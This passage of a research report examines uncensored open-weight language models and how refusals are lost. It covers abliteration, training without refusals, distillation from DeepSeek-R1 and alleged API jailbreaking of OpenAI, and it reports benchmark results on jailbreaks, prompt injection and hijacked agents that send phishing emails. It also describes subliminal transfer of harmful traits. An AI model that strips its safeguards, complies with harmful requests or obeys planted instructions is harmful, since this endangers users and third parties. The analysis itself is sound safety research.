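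Meta's Llama is the most common starting point in the two studies from 2025, but Alibaba's Qwen has been catching up, and 10a Labs' figures work out at about 30% for each model. Sokhansanj found that Qwen's share rose from 16.6% of the models created before March 2025 to 32.1% of those created afterwards. 10a Labs found that Chinese models, including Qwen, were the base for 1% of new uncensored repositories in early 2024 and 55% in the second quarter of 2025, after which their share levelled off at around half. 10a Labs thinks developers choose Qwen because it is widely used, not because it is Chinese. The most popular size is 3 to 8 billion parameters, since models of that size run on a good laptop.

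Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per model, or about 179 million in total. But nearly half of these went to ten models. Mistral-7B-v0.1, an ordinary base model that never had refusals to remove, led with 20 million. Sokhansanj's total of 43.1 million is more useful, although it lacks figures for a tenth of the repositories. It is only slightly more than the 38.4 million downloads of a single popular Qwen model. Neither total is the number of users, because one person may download the same model many times.

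Ollama's download figures for Hartford's own models are easier to interpret. Its page for the Mixtral version of Dolphin shows 815,400 downloads, and its page titled *Uncensored version of Wizard LM model* shows 53,500 for WizardLM-Uncensored. 10a Labs also found 1,643 public software projects that use uncensored models, 30% of which relied on Dolphin. It attributes that share mainly to Dolphin's place in Ollama's library, which lets developers add the model to a project with one command.

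Models labeled "uncensored" serve a wide range of purposes. According to Lin and colleagues, about 30% of the models are advertised for sexual role-play and under 4% for offensive cybersecurity. One of the most-liked models in their collection is r1-1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that the search company Perplexity retrained to answer political questions censored in China. Hartford's argument about culture applies much better to r1-1776 than to Dolphin.

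### Harmful compliance and general ability

Lin and colleagues compared uncensored models with the models they came from. They chose 12 for each production method and sent them 55 harmful requests covering 11 kinds of harm.

| How developers made the uncensored model | Compliance of the model it came from | Compliance of the uncensored model |
|---|---|---|
| Training on uncensored data | 20.6% | 77.6% |
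| Direct alteration of the weights | 12.5% | 68.0% |
| Merging with other models | 62.5% | 65.8% |
| Compression | 71.9% | 68.1% |

Training and alteration make cautious models compliant, each raising the compliance rate by more than 55 percentage points. Merging and compression usually start from a model that is already uncensored, so they change little. The difference between training and alteration is too small to mean much, since each group has only 12 models and the starting points differ. These rates count any reply without a stock refusal phrase as compliant, which could include evasive or useless answers. However, GPT-4o also scored the replies for harm from 1 to 5, and the average for the trained models rose from 1.7 to 4.4, so most of the compliance appears to be real.

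The "uncensored data" in the first row includes both data with the refusals taken out, as in Hartford's method, and toxic data, which contains harmful answers for the model to imitate. Of the 637 trained models whose data Lin and colleagues could trace, 183 had used data with the refusals taken out and 454 had used toxic data.

Sokhansanj got a similar result with 50 unsafe requests. On average, twenty modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests and five unmodified models with 19.2%. These are group averages, so they don't compare each modified model with its own original. One of the unmodified models, a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, complied with 39%, and the other four averaged about 14%. Bigger models were no more compliant than smaller ones. The modified models still refused some requests, regardless of the claims in their model cards.

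It is less clear whether these models lose general ability. Sokhansanj concludes that developers do not have to trade ability for compliance, citing earlier experiments in which removing safeguards did little damage. His own evidence covers only errors: 2.6% of the modified models' replies were nonsense and another 0.6% failed, compared with none from the unmodified models. That rules out widespread breakdown, but a model that writes fluently could still have become worse at mathematics or programming. Neither he nor Lin and colleagues ran ordinary benchmarks on the models before and after modification. There is little reason to expect a large loss in a model trained Hartford's way, because it learns from the same helpful answers as the original, without the refusals.

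### Trained without refusals, or altered after release

WizardLM-Uncensored and Dolphin began as base models that had never learned to refuse. Developers now make most new uncensored models by taking a finished, safety-tuned open-weight model and changing its weights directly so that it stops refusing. This method, which the open-weight community calls abliteration, needs no teacher model or set of answers to train on.

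Training was the more common method at first. Lin and colleagues, whose collection runs to about March 2025, identified 1,620 trained models and 548 altered ones. Altered models have since become more common. NPR found more than 6,000 of them listed on Hugging Face in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, and reported NCITE's finding that they outnumber models uncensored in other ways.

Automation explains much of the change. 10a Labs found that developers published about 89 original uncensored models a month in the 22 months before Weidmann's tool appeared in November 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards. The tool accounted for 54% of new originals in the first quarter of 2026. The number of accounts producing them also grew, from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. Developers could now use a ready-made program instead of having to understand a model's internals, or clean a dataset and pay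 for training.

So the number of uncensored models doesn't measure how many models were distilled, and it provides little evidence about what happens to refusals when a student model learns from a closed one.

Some models combine the two methods. The uncensored chat service Venice.ai commissioned a new Dolphin model that, according to 10a Labs, used both fine-tuning and direct alteration. Venice reports that the model refuses 2.2% of requests. Some of the most compliant models in Sokhansanj's test had also gone through both. The title of one 2026 model on Hugging Face includes both Claude 4.6 Opus and the word "Uncensored", which suggests distillation followed by removal of refusals. But a title is poor evidence of how a model was trained, and one user opened a discussion there to say that the model did not seem to be uncensored at all.

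### What the hosting platforms allow

Hugging Face has rules that could apply to these models. Its *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) makes consent the company's central value and says it will intervene in disputes "only when necessary". Its content policy, as quoted in *Hugging Face Content Policy* (2026) by ConductAtlas, an archive of online terms, requires users to take "appropriate steps" before uploading anything to minimise the risk that it could generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* quotes bans on malicious code and on content designed to gain unauthorised access to computers. Hugging Face can remove content and suspend accounts, and according to ConductAtlas, it also reserves the right to moderate other material as machine learning develops.

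These clauses depend on what a model is for or what it could produce, so a model without refusals does not automatically breach them. But the duty on uploaders is hard to reconcile with promising on the model card that the model will comply with any request. In Lin and colleagues' tests, uncensored models answered 66% of requests in the child abuse category, while models that still had safeguards answered 21%.

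Hugging Face has enforced its policy lightly. Lin and colleagues write that the company does not screen uploads for uncensored models but acts when users report them. Of the 11,598 models the researchers found, 1,916 (16.5%) carried the label "Not-For-All-Audiences", which adds a warning that visitors can click through to reach the model's page. In *Add the "Not-For-All-Audiences" Tag*, a Hugging Face employee, no-mad, asked the owner of one unfiltered model to add the label, and the model stayed available.

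Stokel-Walker reports that Hugging Face took down one model marketed for cyberattacks but left many others up. An account with 936 repackaged models has also disappeared from the site since 10a Labs collected its data, though the company gives no reason. *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, notes that the platform says it removes models that break its rules, but that users have still uploaded harmful ones.

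Other distributors vary in how they treat uncensored models. Ollama goes further than allowing uploads by offering both of Hartford's model families in its own library and describing them as uncensored. OpenRouter, which gives access to models running on other companies' computers, listed only one uncensored model among 529 when Sokhansanj checked in October 2025. He also notes that the Chinese government regulates access to such models on ModelScope, a Chinese repository.

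Stricter rules on one site may move the models to another. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes this happening with image generators. When the sharing site Civitai banned models of real people under pressure from payment processors, its users organized to copy them to Hugging Face. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the uncensored language models on Hugging Face had already spread to five other platforms, and Weidmann told NPR that he is preparing to keep his tool available if the large sites start removing altered models.

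If Hugging Face wanted to reduce the supply, 10a Labs' figures suggest it should start with the accounts that repackage models. Most producers published a single model, but three redistributors made 52% of the repackaged versions, which are the easiest to run at home. Removing those accounts would not delete the copies users have already saved.

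## DeepSeek-R1 and the six small models distilled from it

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its open-weight reasoning model R1 and six smaller models distilled from it. Unlike Hartford, DeepSeek showed no aim of removing refusals from the training data. But five of the six smaller models started as base models that had never learned to refuse, and DeepSeek has not described any safety training for them. The release also set off a dispute over unauthorized distillation, because OpenAI accused DeepSeek of training on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek has documented its own distillation of R1 into the six smaller models in detail.

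### OpenAI's accusation and DeepSeek's answer

OpenAI normally hides its models' reasoning traces. According to Interconnects, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of stealing those traces by jailbreaking the API, which means wording requests so that a model reveals what it should withhold. Interconnects cites no evidence for the charge. A provider's best evidence would be its account records, which outsiders can't inspect. Similarities to OpenAI's style in DeepSeek's models would prove little, since text from ChatGPT is all over the web and any model trained on web pages will pick some of it up.

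DeepSeek answered in its research paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which *Nature* published in September 2025 after peer review. The company says that V3-Base, the base model underneath R1, was trained only on "plain web pages and e-books". It acknowledges that some of the pages contained "a significant number of OpenAI-model-generated answers", from which V3-Base may have learned indirectly. It denies intentionally adding text from OpenAI's models during the cooldown phase of pre-training.

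This denial addresses only part of the accusation. Stolen reasoning traces would be most useful after pre-training, when a developer fine-tunes the model on selected examples. DeepSeek gives no general denial for that stage, but it does describe where R1's reasoning examples came from.

The account begins with R1-Zero, which DeepSeek made by applying reinforcement learning directly to V3-Base, with no example solutions to imitate. The model made 16 attempts at each question, and simple rules checked whether the answer was right and in the required format. DeepSeek's version of the advantage also divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores:

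$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

If four well-formatted attempts out of 16 are right, each gets an advantage of about 1.73, and each wrong attempt gets about −0.58. Over the full training run, the model's score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This training loop requires questions with checkable answers, but no text from another company's model.

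R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English, so DeepSeek collected thousands of its correct solutions, had people and a language model rewrite them in a more natural style, and used them to start training R1. According to this account, the reasoning came from DeepSeek's own model. DeepSeek also trained R1 on part of the fine-tuning data for V3, its ordinary chat model. Guo and colleagues do not trace where all of that data came from.

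V3-Base could have already absorbed OpenAI's reasoning from the web, so DeepSeek repeated the method on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model. The trained model scored 22.3% on the same competition, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. This is good evidence that a model can learn to reason this way without OpenAI's traces, but it can't show that DeepSeek never used any. DeepSeek says it gave reviewers its fine-tuning and reinforcement learning data, though reviewers can't check for any data DeepSeek might have left out.

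What DeepSeek admits is that an unknown amount of OpenAI's text reached its base model through the web. The more serious charge, that it took hidden traces directly, rests on OpenAI's word. (Anthropic made a separate accusation in 2026, about Claude.)

### How DeepSeek trained the six students

The dataset used to train the six small models contains 804,745 examples: 395,285 in mathematics, 211,129 in programming, 20,519 in science and logic, and 177,812 in general tasks, including creative writing, role-play and factual questions. For the reasoning questions, DeepSeek sampled several solutions and kept only the correct ones. Guo and colleagues put the cost of creating the data at $10,000 of computing time.

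DeepSeek then fine-tuned each student on these examples for two or three passes, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. This settles the disagreement between Epoch AI and Hugging Face in Hugging Face's favour, because the students learned from R1's text rather than its token probabilities.

The table lists the models DeepSeek started from and the distilled models' scores on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems on which R1 scored 65.9%.

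| Student | Starting model | Safety-tuned beforehand? | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | No | 16.9% |
| Qwen 7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | No | 37.6% |
| Llama 8B | Llama-3.1-8B | No | 39.6% |
| Qwen 14B | Qwen2.5-14B | No | 53.1% |
| Qwen 32B | Qwen2.5-32B | No | 57.2% |
| Llama 70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Yes | 57.5% |

Guo and colleagues do not report how the starting models scored, but one of their experiments gives a better idea of what distillation added. They trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning instead of R1's examples. It scored 47.0% on AIME and 40.2% on LiveCodeBench, while the distilled model of the same size scored 72.6% and 57.2%. For a model this small, training on a strong model's reasoning took less compute and produced better results than reinforcement learning.

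Even the smallest student beat GPT-4o on AIME, where GPT-4o scored only 9.3%, but it fell well short of GPT-4o's 49.9% on GPQA.

DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT License, which lets people use, alter and redistribute the model and train other models on its outputs. Someone who distils R1 therefore does not face the ban on building competing models found in OpenAI's terms. The licence also does not require safety tuning.

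### Where the students could have learned to refuse

Of the six distilled models, only the 70-billion-parameter Llama model could lose refusals during distillation, because Meta had already safety-tuned its starting model. The other five could only gain refusals, from DeepSeek's examples or from their pre-training text.

DeepSeek did give R1 itself some safety training. It trained a reward model on 106,000 prompts with replies labelled safe or unsafe, then used that model's scores in the last stage of R1's reinforcement learning. The reward model scored R1's reasoning as well as its final answers. However, the reasoning examples used to train the six small models came from an earlier version of R1, which had not yet been through this stage, its main safety training.

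Any refusals in the dataset were probably among the general examples, which make up 22% of the total. DeepSeek reused part of V3's fine-tuning data for these examples but does not say how many refusals that data included. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), which studied the 7- and 8-billion-parameter distilled models, notes that DeepSeek documented no safety-specific training for them.

DeepSeek also published the weights of R1-Zero. That model had rewards for correct answers and tidy formatting and no safety training of any kind.

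### The 70B student against the Llama model it came from

The fairest way to test whether the Llama 70B student lost refusals is to compare it with Llama 3.3 70B, its starting model. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison with GPT-4o as the judge. Higher figures in the table are worse. The figures for the first four tests are the share of replies or conversations that were not safe, calculated from the paper's safety rates. Those for the last two are the share of attacks that succeeded.

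| Test | Size | Llama 3.3 70B | 70B student | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that break laws or company policies (AIR-Bench) | 5,694 | 47.1% | 54.0% | 48.4% |
| Help with cyberattacks | 377 | 72.9% | 77.7% | 92.6% |
| Misuse of a tool that runs code | 500 | 29.6% | 56.8% | 50.4% |
| Simulated phishing conversations | 200 | 96.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Jailbreaks | 810 | 82.1% | 74.6% | 73.9% |
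| Instructions planted in the input (prompt injection) | 251 | 25.1% | 39.0% | 40.2% |

The distilled model did worse on the first four tests, and its failure rate for misuse of the code tool was nearly double Llama's. The gap on cyberattacks is about 18 requests and could be due to chance. Before distillation, Llama already gave unsafe replies to almost half of the AIR-Bench requests and took part in nearly every phishing conversation, so on some tests distillation could not have raised the failure rate much.

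On AIR-Bench and the code tool, the distilled model was less safe than both Llama and R1. If it had only picked up R1's final behaviour, it would have scored between the two. One likely reason is that its training examples came from before R1's safety stage. Another is that fine-tuning can unintentionally weaken refusals, as Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). Zhou and colleagues favour the second explanation, but their comparison can't distinguish between them.

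The student was more compliant than Llama on some tests but not on others. It resisted jailbreaks somewhat better, and the researchers saw cases where a reasoning model recognized the danger while working through the request. It also fully answered slightly fewer of 250 harmless requests, 94.8% compared with Llama's 96.8%. On AIR-Bench, it did 11 points better than Llama on hateful and toxic content but more than 20 points worse on security risks. Its refusals may have weakened most on security risks because more than a quarter of the students' training examples were programming tasks, which resemble requests for malicious code, but nobody has tested that explanation on this model.

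Reasoning also changes how a model refuses. Llama usually refuses immediately. Zhou and colleagues found that R1 and its student usually decide whether to refuse in the reasoning trace, and that they don't refuse if the trace includes no discussion of safety. Sometimes the trace contains information that the final answer leaves out, and anyone running an open-weight model can read it. In one case, a model's trace listed ways of getting into the United Nations' computer networks, then noted that this would be illegal, and the model declined in its final answer. On AIR-Bench, 46.0% of the 70B student's final answers were safe, compared with 40.4% of its traces.

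When the student did help, it was more capable than Llama. In the phishing conversations, an automated grader rated its persuasion and related skills at 1.96 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.61 for Llama.

### All six students on a Chinese test

Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) tested all six distilled models in *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*. The researchers work for the telecoms company China Unicom. They used CHiSafetyBench, a Chinese-language benchmark with multiple-choice questions about recognizing risky content and open-ended questions that a model should refuse. They do not say who or what judged the answers to the open-ended questions.

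They compared each student with the "Instruct" version of the same Qwen or Llama model, which its developer had trained as an assistant, and treated that version as the student's starting point. According to DeepSeek's list, only the 70B student started from an Instruct version. In the other five pairs, both models were trained separately from the same base model, so a lower refusal rate in the student doesn't mean that distillation removed any safety behavior.

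| Model | Refused, Instruct version | Refused, student | Harmful replies, Instruct version | Harmful replies, student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 59.0% | 59.0% | 15.8% | 7.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 64.2% | 60.5% | 7.1% | 3.0% |
| Llama 8B | 60.7% | 59.4% | 3.7% | 3.0% |
| Qwen 14B | 63.9% | 59.4% | 0.0% | 1.3% |
| Qwen 32B | 63.7% | 62.9% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| Llama 70B | 52.5% | 55.1% | 6.9% | 3.5% |

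Zhang and colleagues conclude that distillation generally harmed safety. But the five student models that began as base models refused about 60% of the questions, nearly as many as the Instruct versions. They probably learned much of this behavior from DeepSeek's general examples, much as the Berkeley student models learned caution from ChatGPT.

The 70B student refused slightly more than its starting model and gave half as many harmful replies, which seems to contradict the results in English. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Llama had been trained on little Chinese text and that DeepSeek's examples helped it understand the questions. The student's refusals rose from 72.2% to 81.2% on questions that violate social values, a category that includes violence and terrorism, but fell from 25.9% to 19.8% on discrimination. Its accuracy on the multiple-choice questions fell from 87.4% to 82.6%.

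The two studies show only that training on R1's examples weakened one safety-tuned model's refusals in English, most clearly for misuse of code. A Chinese test of the same model showed a small improvement. The results for the other five models don't establish that distillation removed refusals, but a user who picks one of them over the Instruct version may still get a less cautious model. Zhang and colleagues, and Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) in *THINKSAFE*, have since retrained models distilled from R1 to make them safer.

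### R1 with and without DeepSeek's filter

DeepSeek published an unusually detailed safety report that covers R1 and V3 but not the six distilled models. The report distinguishes the downloadable model from DeepSeek's own service, which adds a filter that is not part of R1's weights. The service flags suspicious conversations using a keyword list, sends each one to V3 with a list of safety standards, and withdraws the reply if V3 finds a violation.

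For its main test, DeepSeek wrote 1,120 questions in Chinese and English, covering 28 kinds of harm, and had GPT-4o judge the replies. It then combined the questions with jailbreaks from a collection of 2,232 templates.

| Model | Unsafe replies, plain questions | Unsafe replies, with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| R1 alone | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| R1 with DeepSeek's filter | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| V3 alone | 17.6% | 36.4% |
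| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% |

The filter provides most of the protection against jailbreaks. The filtered service also rejected 27.3% of the plain questions, compared with 5.6% for R1 alone.

Guo and colleagues describe R1's safety without an outside filter as "moderate" and comparable to GPT-4o's. That is fair for the plain questions, but on the jailbreaks the unfiltered R1 gave unsafe replies almost three times as often as GPT-4o. The figures for other companies' models include any outside filters those companies used, which makes the comparison a little unfair to DeepSeek. But people who download R1 get only the model, so its unfiltered results are the ones that matter for an open-weight release.

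The same gap appears on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, where R1 scored 89.3 out of 100 for safety with the filter and 35.0 without it. DeepSeek attributes much of the low score to copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics, which are less alarming than requests about weapons or malware. Hiding the reasoning trace raised the unfiltered score to 58.0, which fits the finding that traces can be less safe than answers. R1 did worse in an outside test by a Cisco subsidiary and the University of Pennsylvania, cited by Zhang and colleagues, in which attacks succeeded for all 50 of the HarmBench requests tried.

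DeepSeek says that jailbreaks are a more serious problem for open-weight models because people who run them locally don't have the kind of safety filter that DeepSeek uses. It advises developers who build services on R1 to add one, and it published its own review prompt. It also warns that further fine-tuning could undo the protections in the weights.

### The US government's evaluations

In 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, tested three DeepSeek models: R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, released that September, reports that R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak,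 compared with 8% for the US models.

CAISI also tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks using software tools. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the leading US models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from the user's task. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. The user is the victim in these attacks, so the test measures a different weakness from willingness to help a malicious user.

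The evaluation had a political purpose as well as a technical one, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented it as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI". In its summary, NIST does not say whether the closed US models were tested with their providers' filters on, which could explain part of the gap. It also gives only a combined figure for the US models, so readers can't see how gpt-oss, the only open-weight model among them, did alone. Still, the 94% is easy to believe, because DeepSeek itself reported 85.9% for unfiltered R1 under jailbreaks, using different questions and attacks.

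These results cover DeepSeek's own large models. They show that R1's refusals were weak under attack, regardless of what DeepSeek may have taken from OpenAI, but they do not measure what the six smaller models gained or lost when they were distilled from R1.

CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a newer open-weight model, in April 2026. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) puts it about eight months behind the leading US models and roughly level with GPT-5. DeepSeek's own benchmarks placed it close to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. The evaluation covers cybersecurity, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning, mathematics and cost, but it reports no results on malicious requests, so it does not show whether DeepSeek's refusals have improved since R1-0528.

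## Controlled experiments on whether refusals survive distillation

The tests of DeepSeek's students compared finished models, and only one of the six had safety tuning before distillation. In a controlled experiment, researchers train the student themselves and give it the same test before and after training. Three groups did this between December 2025 and September 2026, each with a different kind of training data, and most of their students became less safe. All three relied mainly on LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones.

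### A student of a medical model

Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, sent 48,000 harmless questions from public medical datasets to Meditron-7B, a medical language model. They used 25,000 of its answers to train the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The training took 16 hours on one data-centre chip and cost about $12. They then sent 50 harmful requests to the teacher, the student and the original Llama. The requests covered ten categories, including drug misuse, self-harm and biological weapons. The classifier Llama Guard labelled each reply safe or unsafe.

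| Model | Unsafe replies to 50 requests | Share, with 95% interval | Unsafe replies to 5,000 reworded requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meditron-7B (teacher) | 33 | 66% (52 to 78%) | 48.9% |
| Llama 3 8B before training | 23 | 46% (33 to 60%) | 47.7% |
| Student | 43 | 86% (74 to 93%) | 65.3% |

The intervals for the student and the teacher overlap slightly, but both models answered the same 50 requests, so it is fairer to compare them request by request. They differed on ten, and the student was the unsafe one every time. If the models were equally safe, a split that lopsided would happen about once in 500 experiments. The larger test also found the student less safe, but it adds less evidence than its size suggests because another language model produced its prompts by rewording each prompt in a small set about 100 times.

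The student was clearly less safe than its teacher, Meditron, but we can learn little from this about whether students inherit safety. Meditron itself gave unsafe replies to 33 of the 50 requests, so even a perfect copy would have failed on those. It also gave more unsafe replies than the original Llama did, although Jahan and Sun assume that it is safety-tuned.

The labels are also hard to reconcile. By a separate count, Meditron gave a substantive answer to only 7 of the 50 requests (14%), so at least 26 of its 33 replies labeled unsafe must have been counted as refusals. Either Llama Guard marked some refusals as unsafe, or some harmful answers were counted as refusals.

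It is also unclear whether the student learned much from Meditron. Jahan and Sun describe the imitation as close, but on one measure of similarity in meaning to Meditron's answers, the student's answers to ordinary medical questions scored 0.42, below the original Llama's 0.50. On a second measure, the student scored slightly higher than Llama, 0.35 to 0.32. Both measures compare the answers with Meditron's, not with correct medical advice.

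The comparison with the original Llama is more informative. The student and the original differed on 22 requests, and the student was the unsafe one on 21. Unsafe replies also rose with the amount of training, from 38 of 50 after 5,000 examples to 43 after 10,000. So fine-tuning on harmless medical answers made Llama 3 much less safe. Jahan and Sun did not train a second Llama on human-written answers to the same questions, so the cause could be fine-tuning in general rather than the teacher.

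### Students of a safe teacher

The medical student model was trained without harmful requests. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026; a different group from the one at China Unicom) tried almost the reverse. They wanted to make open-weight models safer in languages other than English, where safety tuning is often weaker. They trained three safety-tuned chat models on answers from o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, to about 28,000 prompts from a multilingual safety test.

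They tested the students on 3,150 other harmful prompts in ten languages and used GPT-4o to judge the replies. o1-mini itself gave unsafe replies to 3.1% of these prompts.

| Student | Before training | After training on all answers | After training on plain refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

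All three students became less safe after learning from a teacher safer than any of them. When the group repeated the training with different random seeds, the change in Llama was too small to distinguish from chance, but Gemma averaged 19.7% and Qwen 8.6%. Training all of Gemma's weights gave 19.8%, so LoRA was not the cause. Three larger models, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, also became less safe, by 0.9 to 8.4 percentage points. The three original students also lost 5 to 8 points on a test of school maths problems.

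A language model classed 57% of o1-mini's answers as plain refusals and 33% as "boundary" answers, which handle a sensitive subject carefully without declining. Some boundary answers discussed controversial history, and others worked through multiple-choice questions about safe behaviour. The last column shows the most useful result: when Zhang and colleagues removed the boundary answers, Llama and Qwen ended up safer than they had started. Gemma still got worse, but by less than half as much as it had with them included.

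This resembles what the Berkeley group found in 2023, when student models copied ChatGPT's confident style but not its knowledge. A capable teacher model can work out which parts of a sensitive question to answer, while a small student may find it easier to learn that such questions get an answer. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. Removing the boundary answers also made the dataset much smaller, which could be a simpler explanation for part of the improvement, and the experiment did not include an equally small random selection for comparison.

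Some of o1-mini's answers may also have been plainly unsafe, because the group used them without filtering them. If o1-mini failed as often on the training prompts as it did on the test, around 870 of the examples showed it complying with a harmful request. That would be a substantial number, because Bianchi and colleagues changed a model's behaviour with a few hundred examples of refusals.

Qwen's safety declined partly because its ability improved. Before training, 87% of its replies to the Swahili prompts were irrelevant or garbled and counted as neither safe nor unsafe. Training reduced that share by about 10 percentage points and raised the share of unsafe replies by about as much. Across the three languages with the least training text available, Qwen's rate of unsafe replies rose from 8.0% to 14.1%, a much larger increase than in the other languages. Low compliance in such languages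 can give a false impression of safety, because the model may be unable to follow a request rather than refusing it.

### Ordinary tasks and chat formatting

Most distillation has nothing to do with safety. In September 2026, Budathoki and colleagues studied the ordinary case, in which a developer trains a small safety-tuned model to be more helpful with everyday instructions. They also tested whether it matters if the training data includes the special markers that chat software puts around each message to identify the speaker.

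They paired a larger and a smaller chat model from each of three families and used 15,000 everyday instructions. Half of the loss came from the dataset's reference answers and half from matching the larger model's token probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reference}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{teacher}}$$

The second term rules out closed teachers such as Claude or GPT. But the group also trained models on the reference answers alone, with no teacher, and that comparison matters most. The table gives harmful compliance rates on two public tests.

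| Student and test | Before | Distilled, no markers | Distilled, with markers | Reference answers only, with markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% | 22.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 27.4% | 30.9% | 28.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B, HarmBench | 11.6% | 14.3% | 19.6% | 13.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% | 53.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% | 31.9% |
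| Qwen2.5 3B, SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 34.9% | 41.0% | 41.7% |

Every student trained with the markers became more compliant on both tests. Without the markers, compliance rose less, and Qwen's hardly changed. The students also improved less at their ordinary tasks without them.

The last column shows that Qwen on both tests and Gemma on SORRY-Bench lost as much without a teacher. In these cases, the harm came from further training on helpful answers, whoever wrote them. But for Llama on HarmBench, adding the teacher's probabilities nearly doubled the compliance rate. Zhang and colleagues cite an anonymous conference submission that also found more damage from matching probabilities than from training on text.

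Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the format of the student's training data is the main driver, but their results fit that conclusion poorly. When only the student's data had the markers, Llama's HarmBench rate rose by 1.3 points and Gemma's SORRY-Bench rate by 2.3. The large losses, including Llama's rise of 17.6 points when neither model used markers, appeared only when the student and teacher used the same format. A student may learn more, both good and bad, from a teacher that reads the text in the same form.

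### How unrelated training wears refusals away

Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning a chat model on harmless data can weaken its refusals. At the time, it seemed odd that training a model to summarize articles could have this effect, but later research on the internal workings of language models suggests how it could happen.

As a model reads a request, it represents the text as long lists of numbers, called its internal state. König and colleagues summarize a 2024 finding by Arditi and colleagues that refusals in chat models depend largely on a single direction in this state. Harmful and harmless requests push the state opposite ways along this direction, and the model tends to refuse when the state is far enough towards the harmful side. Safety tuning therefore relies on a small part of the model.

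Training on ordinary answers does not protect that part, because the loss contains no term for harmful requests. If the easiest way to fit the new answers also shifts the refusal direction, the loss does not rise, and training continues. Zhang and colleagues similarly describe their students' decline as "catastrophic forgetting", in which new training overwrites something the model learned earlier.

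Budathoki and colleagues measured how far distillation moved each student's refusal direction, using cosine similarity, which is 1 if the direction has not moved and 0 if it has turned by a right angle. The similarity stayed between 0.97 and 0.99 without chat markers, but with them it fell to 0.53 for Gemma (a turn of about 58 degrees), 0.54 for Qwen (about 57 degrees) and 0.75 for Llama (about 41 degrees). The distance between harmful and harmless requests along the direction also shrank, by 52% in Gemma, 30% in Qwen and 9% in Llama.

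So within each family, the students with larger shifts also complied more. The relationship is much weaker across families. Llama's refusal direction moved least, yet its HarmBench rate rose the most. When Llama trained without markers, its compliance rate more than doubled although the direction barely moved, so something else must also contribute to compliance, at least in Llama.

The smaller distances are compatible with Cao and colleagues' finding that a model can stop refusing while its internal state still separates harmful requests from harmless ones, because two groups can move closer together and still be easy to tell apart. The fine-tuned models probably still encode that a request is harmful, but the signal is too weak, or points in too different a direction, to trigger a refusal. Training on everyday instructions would disturb that signal more than training on school maths, which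 matches the difference Cao and colleagues saw.

### Subliminal learning

In the experiments described so far, refusals weakened because nothing in training maintained them, or because the teacher's careful answers taught the student the wrong lesson. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that a student can pick up its teacher's traits from data that has no visible connection to them.

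In the study's best-known example, a teacher model that prefers owls writes only sequences of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers comes to prefer owls too. The version published in *Nature* in 2026, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, includes teachers with broadly harmful behaviour. Students learned this behaviour from number sequences as well, even after numbers with sinister associations were filtered out.

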